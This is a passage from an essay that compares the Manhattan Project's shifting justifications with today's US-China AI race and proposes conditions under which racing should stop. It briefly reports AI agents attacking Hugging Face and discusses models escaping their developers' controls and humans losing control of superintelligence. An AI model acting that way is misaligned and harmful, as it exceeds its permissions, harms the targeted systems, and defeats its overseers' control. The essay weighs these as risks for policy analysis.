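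Nobody else has confirmed what Groves said there. Rotblat was too stunned to reply, Chadwick said nothing, and Rotblat thought he might have mentioned the remark to one colleague at most. Rotblat's own accounts also differ. In his 1985 account, Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, but in his 1989 account it was only one purpose. The later version is much less shocking because it leaves room for the bomb to have been meant for Germany as well. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Its general sense fits Groves's testimony at the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, where he said that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis.

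The remark also can't fully explain why Rotblat left, since he stayed another eight months. He told The New York Review of Books that the remark shocked him, but that he left because of the news about Germany.

Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed him out. French scientists attached to the project wanted to go home to newly liberated Paris, where their old boss, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a known communist. Groves objected, and the dispute strained relations between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. But the dispute arose in December 1944, and Rotblat insisted in 1989 that he had decided to leave in October, when he heard the news about Germany, and that Chadwick was unhappy about it. If he was right, the dispute may have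 made it easier for him to leave, but it can't have been why he decided to. Sherwin was surprised by the October date, which is earlier than the Strasbourg discovery, but it is less surprising if British scientists had known since 1943.

Rotblat also had private reasons to return to Europe. He planned to help rebuild Polish science after the war, and he had heard nothing from his wife for years. In the spring of 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her at Belzec, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also kept some connection to nuclear weapons work, since for some years he taught physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme.

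He probably left for several reasons, including the one he gave. Leaving may have been easier for him than for an American, because he expected to make his career in Poland. But doubts about his motives don't make his reasoning worse. If he had joined only because of the German threat, the end of that threat removed his reason to stay, whether or not he also missed his family.

### Was he the only one?

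GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986* (1986) introduces Rotblat as the only scientist ever to quit the Manhattan Project. A post on the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he helped to found, makes the narrower claim that he alone left on moral grounds (*Rotblat* (2009)). The New York Review of Books adds "as far as I know". That caution is sensible because the authorities made Rotblat give a family reason for leaving. They could have done the same to anyone else who left on moral grounds, in which case the records would show only the family reason.

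Some scientists also refused to join, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Born had fled Germany in 1933 and considered the Nazi regime "the greatest evil that had ever befallen the human race" (quoted in Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*). He thought that only force could bring it down, but found it detestable to do so by killing women and children in their homes. He therefore believed that some ways of defeating a rival were wrong even when the rival was that evil.

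Isidor Rabi's refusal was more mixed. He turned down a move to Los Alamos partly because his wife didn't want to go and partly because he had hated bombing since seeing photographs of a Japanese air raid near Shanghai. But he advised the laboratory on visits, and he didn't much mind that his work on radar helped the Allies bomb Germany. Radar also helped them fight aircraft and submarines, and his work on it did more to win the war than the atomic bomb. It illustrates Glover's point that a scientist who turns down weapons research may find something more useful to do.

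### Why the others stayed

When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they hadn't left, most cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some were prepared to wait for peace, because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

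This is the verdict of the man who left, and it may be too harsh. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, didn't remember making a decision. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that when the BBC asked him about it shortly before his death, he said rather ruefully that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. People working hard towards a deadline don't often stop to ask whether their original reason still holds.

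The war with Japan was a better reason to continue than curiosity. The fighting was killing large numbers of people, and American planners expected huge losses from the invasion scheduled for 1 November. But the war with Japan could not justify the project in the way that the fear of Hitler had. Japan was known to lack the resources to make an atomic bomb, so nobody was building one to stop a worse country from getting it first. The new justification was that killing many Japanese civilians would end the war sooner and save more lives than it took. Historians still argue about whether the bombs were needed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November even without the bombs or an invasion.

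The project's leaders were considering Japan as a target long before Germany collapsed. In May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. It preferred Japan to Germany partly because the Germans could learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against the Japanese. But Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never had any idea the Allies would use it on Japan. He and the project's leaders were working on the same weapon for different purposes, and secrecy helped keep him from learning theirs.

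Groves also had an institutional reason to continue. On 27 March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to Groves's record, he replied that flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. This record, unlike Rotblat's memoir, dates from the time, and it shows that the men in charge noticed their original reason was about to disappear but didn't change their plans.

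### Trying to change course from inside

Some scientists stayed and tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. Most of them were at the University of Chicago, where scientists had finished the hardest part of their work and had more time to think.

Szilard, who had helped start the project, wrote a memorandum in March 1945 warning that atomic bombs might make the United States less safe, because an enemy could smuggle them into its coastal cities. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April without opening the letter. Szilard then took his memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and by Szilard's account he thought an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

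On 11 June, seven Chicago scientists led by James Franck sent the secretary of war the Franck Report. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would reduce public support for the United States around the world, hasten an arms race and make an agreement to control nuclear weapons less likely. The report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

The report came too late. Its writers didn't know that a committee including Byrnes had recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Franck's laboratory director, Arthur Compton, forwarded the report with a covering note that played it down. He also sat with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on the four-scientist panel that assessed the report's proposal. Within days, the panel answered that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

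Szilard then organized a petition to Truman, dated 17 July, which 70 scientists at Chicago signed. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Groves held up the petition as it went through official channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing.

The Franck group was largely right about the arms race, but its members had no power over the decision to use the bomb. The scientists who meant to speak up after the Trinity test had even less chance, because the bombing of Hiroshima came only three weeks later. This is a warning to anyone who joins an AI project hoping to influence how people use the finished system. If the system is as valuable as its builders expect, the people in charge may have planned how to use it well before it works.

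### What the project has in common with an AI race

The Allies assumed that Germany was doing what they would have done in its place. Analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles in the 1950s, and some Americans may be making it about Chinese AI. Rotblat had doubts because he saw how much money and labour the bomb required and inferred that Germany couldn't spare them, which was a sounder use of the same comparison. One can apply this test to China, which has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. But the shortcut Rotblat feared is more plausible in AI, because Chinese laboratories can learn from American models.

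The Manhattan Project also continued after its original purpose, deterring Hitler, no longer applied. Its supporters then justified it by the planned invasion of Japan, and later by the Soviet threat. This is a shifting rationale, in which people justify continuing a project on grounds that had little to do with starting it. In 1946 Compton wanted an air force with atomic bombs to police the world, and thought that the United States should "keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of totalitarian regimes". He warned that the American monopoly would be short and that the country must act quickly. Some proponents of racing now want something very close to this from AI. Later reasons aren't necessarily bad, and Stalin was a real danger, but people who had agreed to build a bomb to deter Hitler had not agreed to build one for these other purposes.

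The American monopoly was too short for Compton's plan, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the exact dimensions of the Nagasaki bomb, which they copied for their first bomb. Rotblat thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spies, but might have made the kind of mistakes that stopped the Germans. The race against Germany therefore helped a different dictatorship get the bomb sooner. An American AI project could do the same for China, or for some country that nobody is worried about yet, if thieves can copy the finished model.

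Fear that the other side would have a monopoly also made nuclear weapons research hard to stop. After the war Rotblat proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons. His harshest critics were left-wing physicists, including Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, who objected that a moratorium would let the United States dictate to everyone until the Soviets also had a bomb (*Joseph Rotblat* (2009)). Chinese critics of an AI slowdown make almost the same objection today.

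### Where the comparison breaks down

An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Scientists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which is the closest parallel in this history to losing control of AI. They could calculate that risk from known physics and concluded that it wouldn't happen, but nobody can do a similar calculation for advanced AI.

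This makes the bomb much easier to justify than a race to AI. If neither side can lose control of what it builds, d and a in the expected-loss formula are both 0. The loss is then (1 − q)·T, so anything that makes the democracy more likely to be first reduces the loss, however slight the rival's faults. The formula leaves out the harm the democracy might do with the weapon, as the United States did at Hiroshima. But even someone certain that the Allies were right to race Germany could consistently oppose racing China to AI, because the bomb, unlike AI, didn't threaten to destroy its makers without anyone's order.

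Rotblat's plan to own the bomb and never use it would also be hard to follow with AI. A bomb can deter an enemy while it sits in storage, but an AI system is of little use while it is switched off. A government that built one purely as a precaution would be strongly tempted to run it, and running it creates the danger of losing control.

The Allies were also at war. Germany had conquered much of Europe and was murdering millions of people, including Rotblat's wife, so the Allies did not have to guess whether it would misuse a decisive weapon. The United States and China, by contrast, trade with each other and have agreed to hold talks about AI. The German threat also had a clear end, the surrender of 8 May 1945, and the Americans kept working on the bomb even after that. A long rivalry may never have such a clear end, so it would be easier to miss the moment to ask whether to continue.

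Finally, the Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government, and Roosevelt or Truman could have stopped it with an order. Companies build AI to sell it, and their investors and customers would still want better models if China gave up on advanced AI. Rivalry with China therefore explains less of the work on AI than fear of Germany explained of the work on the bomb in 1942. Resigning may also change less, since a researcher's old employer will keep going for commercial reasons. But AI researchers who resign can usually say why in public. They might lose that freedom if the United States put its leading laboratories into a secret government project, as the Manhattan Project's admirers propose.

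### Was it right to start?

Proponents of racing can draw a different lesson. In 1939 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Fission was a German discovery, Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg and access to uranium, and its government was about to start a world war. It was worth spending a great deal of money to prevent even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail, but he could not have known that at the time.

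Waiting for proof that Germany was building a bomb could have been disastrous. The United States needed about three years to build one after it began in earnest in 1942. If Germany had begun a similar effort at the same time, and the Allies had started theirs only when they learned of it a year later, Hitler might have had a year in which he could destroy cities without nuclear retaliation. A country that expects an intelligence explosion has even more reason not to wait, because it might never catch up.

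Truthout's *thoughts on making the bomb* praises Rabi and Rotblat for seeing past an urgency that turned out to be false. The praise is fair, but Rotblat didn't claim that starting work on the bomb had plainly been wrong. He wrote in 1985 that, because he was not an absolute pacifist, he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

This is a good argument for starting work on a dangerous technology under uncertainty. It is a weaker argument for hurrying today, because the United States already has the world's most capable AI and most of the chips. Its position is more like that of the Allies in 1943 than in 1939. By 1943 they had an enormous programme and a poor idea of what their rival was doing. British scientists knew that summer that Germany wasn't going to get the bomb, but the head of the project took more than a year to believe it.

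## When does the justification for racing expire?

Even a lesser-evil justification that was good at the start lasts only while the greater evil is still a threat and the harmful act makes that evil less likely. For example, a driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a pedestrian is justified in hitting that car, but not in hitting another one after the pedestrian is safe.

By Walzer's account, Britain's supreme emergency was over by around the end of 1941, because the country no longer faced defeat. But the British kept bombing German cities until 1945, and most of the civilians they killed died in the later years.

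Developers repeatedly decide whether to race, because they could slow down at each new model. They could prepare for these decisions by setting expiry conditions, which are events named in advance that would end the justification for racing. Rotblat knew when to leave Los Alamos because he had joined to prevent one particular thing. Someone who joins an AI project "because of China" won't know when to leave unless they say what China would have to do, or stop doing, for them to go.

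### Four expiry conditions

The moral case for racing depends on a rival that is trying to win, could win, and wouldn't slow down if the democracy did. The danger racing adds must also be smaller than the harm it averts, and the democracy must be likely to use its victory better than the rival would. If any of these conditions no longer holds, the case ends or becomes much weaker.

| What would end the justification | Sign | Who would see it | What should change |
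|---|---|---|---|
| The rival isn't trying to be first, or has fallen far behind | Tests show a widening gap, and nobody finds a large project pooling chips | Testing institutes and intelligence agencies | Stop racing and spend part of the lead on safety |
| The rival accepts limits that others can check | Inspectors get into its data centres and can count its chips | Inspectors and chip makers | Accept the same limits |
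| The democracy's own AI becomes too dangerous | Models get past controls that their developers expected to hold | Safety staff and outside evaluators | Stop training stronger models until the controls work |
| The democracy's government stops being accountable | It defies courts or elections, or demands AI that obeys one person | Judges, legislators and the engineers who get the order | Stop giving it stronger AI, and divide control of what exists |

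In the illustrative comparison between racing and holding back, racing was justified if T, the badness of rival control, was above about 0.27. If China fell so far behind that the democracy had a 95% chance of being first by racing and a 90% chance by holding back, T would have to be above about 2.1. Chinese rule would then have to be more than twice as bad as extinction to justify racing.

The measured gap between Chinese and American AI models is still a matter of months, but China may be much further behind in chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese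 models. These statements are consistent, because a country with poor chips can still build good models. But Bessent didn't say how far behind China would have to be before American laboratories could slow down.

If China also accepted limits and slowed down, the threshold for T would rise to 0.9, as in the earlier comparison. The calculation depends on what China does, so a promise alone wouldn't raise the threshold.

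The condition about the democracy's own AI is the easiest to quantify. With the other invented figures unchanged, someone who thinks rival rule would be half as bad as extinction should stop racing once the chance that their own side causes a catastrophe passes about 28%, or about 44% if they think rival rule would be just as bad as extinction. Nobody can measure these chances accurately, but a developer who supports racing ought to be able to say what figure would change their mind and what test result would persuade them that the risk had reached it.

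Amodei changed his mind in September 2026 in response to this kind of evidence. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now thinks developers should pursue AI that improves itself "very carefully, if at all". Both reasons concern the danger of the technology, which was part of his argument from the beginning.

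The last condition is hard to enforce because the government that had stopped being accountable would also decide whether to keep racing. In the earlier example, racing stopped being justified once it made tyranny at home likely enough. Courts, legislators and companies would have to act on the warning signs while they still could.

The justification can also expire gradually. Suppose the democracy's chance of being first if it holds back rises from 50% to 60%, and its own risk from racing rises from 20% to 25%. Either change alone would raise the threshold for T to a little over 0.4, but together they raise it to about 0.67. Someone waiting for a Chinese surrender or an obvious disaster would miss this gradual change, so governments and companies should review all four conditions at fixed intervals.

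### How the reasons for building AI have changed

OpenAI began with a lesser-evil argument about Google, an American company, rather than the Chinese Communist Party. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

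In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter with something close to an expiry condition. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

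This was an unusual promise for a company, and it followed from the original worry. If the danger was that a careless developer would build AGI first, OpenAI would have no reason to compete with a careful one that was ahead. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were careful and how close they were. By 2026 there was a decent case that Anthropic qualified. It had the best overall score on the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and in January its chief executive thought that extremely powerful AI might be one or two years away. OpenAI has shown no sign of invoking the clause, and it could reply that it was at least as close itself or that Anthropic was not careful enough.

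By then OpenAI mostly named China as the rival, as in Altman's 2024 newspaper article and the company's 2025 proposals to the Trump administration. The two worries overlapped, since Altman had reportedly brought up China with American intelligence officials as early as 2017.

OpenAI and the Trump administration also gave reasons for racing other than China. When OpenAI announced Stargate, its programme to build huge data centres in America, in January 2025, it promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs and enormous economic benefits. Two days later, Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

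In November 2026 Trump urged towns to welcome data centres for the money. "Make them pay your community, but take advantage", he said, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He added that if companies didn't build in the United States, there was "somebody else outside", and that he would penalize those that tried to build abroad. This is the old argument that someone else will do it if we don't, but the aim is now to avoid losing a construction project.

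### Telling an update from a rationalization

People may reasonably continue a project for a different reason than the one they started it for, just as a doctor may keep a patient on a drug because it turns out to help with a second illness. One way to tell a reasonable update from a rationalization is to ask whether the new reason would have justified starting the project, given what people now know about the danger.

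Changing the reason for racing from Google to China passes this test only if a worldwide dictatorship would be much worse than a careless company and China was trying to build AGI first. If both are true, the new reason was stronger than the old one. There was little evidence in 2017 that the Chinese state was racing, and there is still fairly little.

Jobs and growth come nowhere near justifying the risk of racing. In the illustrative comparison, racing added 7 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe about as bad as extinction. With some 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to roughly 560 million expected deaths. Nobody would have proposed starting such a project to create a few hundred thousand jobs. "Dominance" alone is not an adequate justification either, because it leaves open what the dominant country would prevent or achieve.

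Medicine is a harder case. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He has hoped for such cures throughout his work on AI, so this isn't a shifting rationale, but it may not justify racing. If AI is about to cure most diseases, many people would die because of a year's delay. However, those who die in an AI catastrophe wouldn't benefit from the cures, and a slower programme could still produce them.

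A developer close to superintelligence needs a better reason to continue than it needed to start. Some of the money has already been spent, but most of the danger lies ahead, because the most capable models will be the hardest to control. By contrast, when most of a project's cost is in the past, a reason too weak to justify starting it can be strong enough to justify finishing it. If a bridge is nine-tenths built, the last tenth may be worth its price even if the whole bridge was a mistake.

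Trump's view of superintelligence also makes it hard for him to use the lesser-evil argument. He has called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration says "super intelligence", or SI, where others say AI.) If he is right, building it needs no special justification. But if he is wrong about the danger, he can't say he accepted it to prevent something worse.

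### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

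Under Anthropic's old promise, the danger of its own models was sufficient reason to stop, but under the new policy it is a reason only if Anthropic is well ahead. The change has some merit, because if an equally capable and less careful company will continue regardless, a pause by Anthropic alone prevents little harm and gives that company the lead. Carlsmith makes a similar argument in Anthropic's defense.

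But Anthropic almost never has a significant lead. Amodei thinks the top American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If three companies at the same level all adopted this policy, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became, because each could truthfully say that the other two were just as advanced. The policy also has little to do with authoritarian rule, because the competitor most likely to overtake Anthropic is American. A company could fix part of this problem by promising to pause whenever its closest competitors made the same promise and let outsiders verify it.

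Anthropic has behaved better than its policy requires. It stopped some of its riskier training in August 2026, and later postponed its next model by at least six weeks, although its competitors were close. Those decisions suggest the company still treats danger as a reason to slow down. They also show that a short pause depended less on having a lead than the policy implies.

### Selling chips to the rival

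A government that considers a race vital should be reluctant to supply its rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia, the leading chip maker, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The next month, the Commerce Department began to consider each application for such sales separately instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

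Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce the supply available to Americans. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to follow screening rules, and the government charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country.

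The government had several reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Trump made a similar point in November, according to WGCU: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". The H200 is also two generations behind Nvidia's leading product, and the administration never agreed to sell the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

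Few chips reached China at first. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was also restricting them to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries that August, and that each was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Around 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. Even so, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

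The checks on buyers look weak. One approved company, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing, but *The New York Times* found an empty building there, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. New Matrix's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

The policy tightened again in November, after a spying scandal had led to Huang's resignation. Beijing denied spying on him. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against letting Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and required new licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The same day Trump said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A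 day later Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped its licensed shipments to China.

The government could sell the chips and still have been sincere about the race. If China would otherwise build a better chip industry of its own, selling it older chips might slow it down in the long run. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in is some evidence that it also thinks depending on American suppliers would hold it back. But the argument is strongest if China's own chips would soon be good enough, and Bessent thinks they are many years behind.

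The sales do show how much of its lead the government was willing to risk for other goals. If they raised China's computing power by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the American lead would shrink by nearly four weeks, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate. Alexander estimates that modest safety rules would shorten it by three to six days. An official who accepts the loss from the sales for the sake of Nvidia's market share can't consistently oppose those rules on the grounds that every day counts.

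### The dialogue with China

The checkable limits in the second row of the table would require an agreement, and the United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

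In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

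Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that "AI remains under human control". Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any.

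Nobody has defined these guardrails. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when NBC asked what the minimum would involve, Trump said they hadn't gone into definitions. According to VOA, the two governments left the military understanding out of their written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. WGCU's and VOA's accounts of the summit mention no exchange of testing methods. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule that same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

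Even a working alert channel would not limit how fast either country develops AI, but it could make limits easier to establish later. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. They would also need technical staff. Inspectors would need much of the same reporting system and expertise. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

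So this condition hasn't been met, and Bessent says the military understanding won't affect the competition. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A date for technical talks or a shared definition of a reportable incident would be better evidence of progress than another statement that humans should stay in control.

### Why projects outlive their reasons

Large projects give many people a stake in continuing them, as the atomic bomb project did for Groves. Money already spent on data centres can't justify spending more, but an executive who stops must explain the unused data centres to investors.

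Employees face a smaller version of the same problem. Their savings may be tied up in company shares, their friends are colleagues, and their skills are worth most at a competitor. They have so much to lose by stopping that it's easier to believe the work is still necessary, and few of them cynically decide to ignore the danger.

Secrecy makes it harder to notice when a reason for racing no longer holds. Intelligence agencies know most about China's projects, and companies know most about their own models' failures, so the people with the best evidence often work for the organizations that would have to stop. At least one body outside the government and the companies should therefore be able to see the evidence and publish its conclusions.

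The goal of the race also changes. In 2024 a congressional commission wanted the United States to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. If those people are right, the race the commission proposed is over, but nobody has suggested stopping, and people in Washington now talk about superintelligence. The goal of keeping a lead over China is even less likely to be completed, since the lead has to be renewed every month, and nobody Qian asked could say how large it had to be.

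### People who left

Several people resigned from AI companies in 2026 because of such worries. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values. In September NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, had quit before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Recently departed employees also testified about the risks at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

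It is hard to find anything these resignations changed directly. Amodei published his call to slow down within days of Coxon's departure, but he did not list resignations among his two reasons. Anthropic can also replace a researcher who resigns, perhaps with someone less worried, which is the point the older chemist makes to George.

Resignations may do more good as evidence. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn people is more believable than one paid to reassure them, especially if the warning is specific. A legislator learns very little from "The world is in peril." If the researcher stated that a company had released a model that had failed a particular test, the legislator would learn that an expiry condition might have been met. California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain violations, which should make such statements easier to make.

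Warnings can also come from the people building AI. Alexandr Wang, who had once warned Congress about China's spending on AI, later became Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November 2026, while in that job, he published an essay in which he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Wang's job made his warning harder to dismiss, but he was still in charge of building the technology.

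### Could China exploit the conditions?

A proponent of racing might object that if the United States published its conditions for stopping, China would know how to make it stop. If the United States promised to slow down once China was 18 months behind, Chinese laboratories could keep their best models private and look weaker than they were. If the United States promised to match any limits that inspectors could check, China could open most of its data centres and hide one. Long negotiations over inspections would also give a country that was behind more time to catch up.

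This is a serious problem for the conditions that depend on China's behaviour. Governments could partly address it by relying on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a giant data centre's demand for electricity and chips. They could also keep the exact thresholds secret but show them to a legislative committee or an independent panel, so that officials couldn't quietly change them later.

The response should also be gradual and reversible. A country with a seven-month lead could slow down for a month, check what its rival did, and then decide about the next month. If China cheated, America would lose only a few weeks. This works less well near an intelligence explosion, when a few weeks might be decisive, so the leading country should try it before then.

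China has much less opportunity to exploit the other two conditions. It could try to sabotage an American model to make it look dangerous, or spread false stories about the American government, but engineers and courts can investigate both. If an American laboratory can't control its own AI, the possibility that China is cheating doesn't make that AI any safer to build, though it might still be a reason to keep other defences, such as export controls and protection against theft.

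Conditions that are too rigid could also force a government to stop for a reason that no longer matters, or to continue because nobody had foreseen a new danger. It would be better for the conditions to shift the burden of proof. Until one of them is met, those who want to stop a project have to explain why. After that, those who want to continue should have to make a new case to people who don't profit from the decision, and the project should slow down until they have made it.
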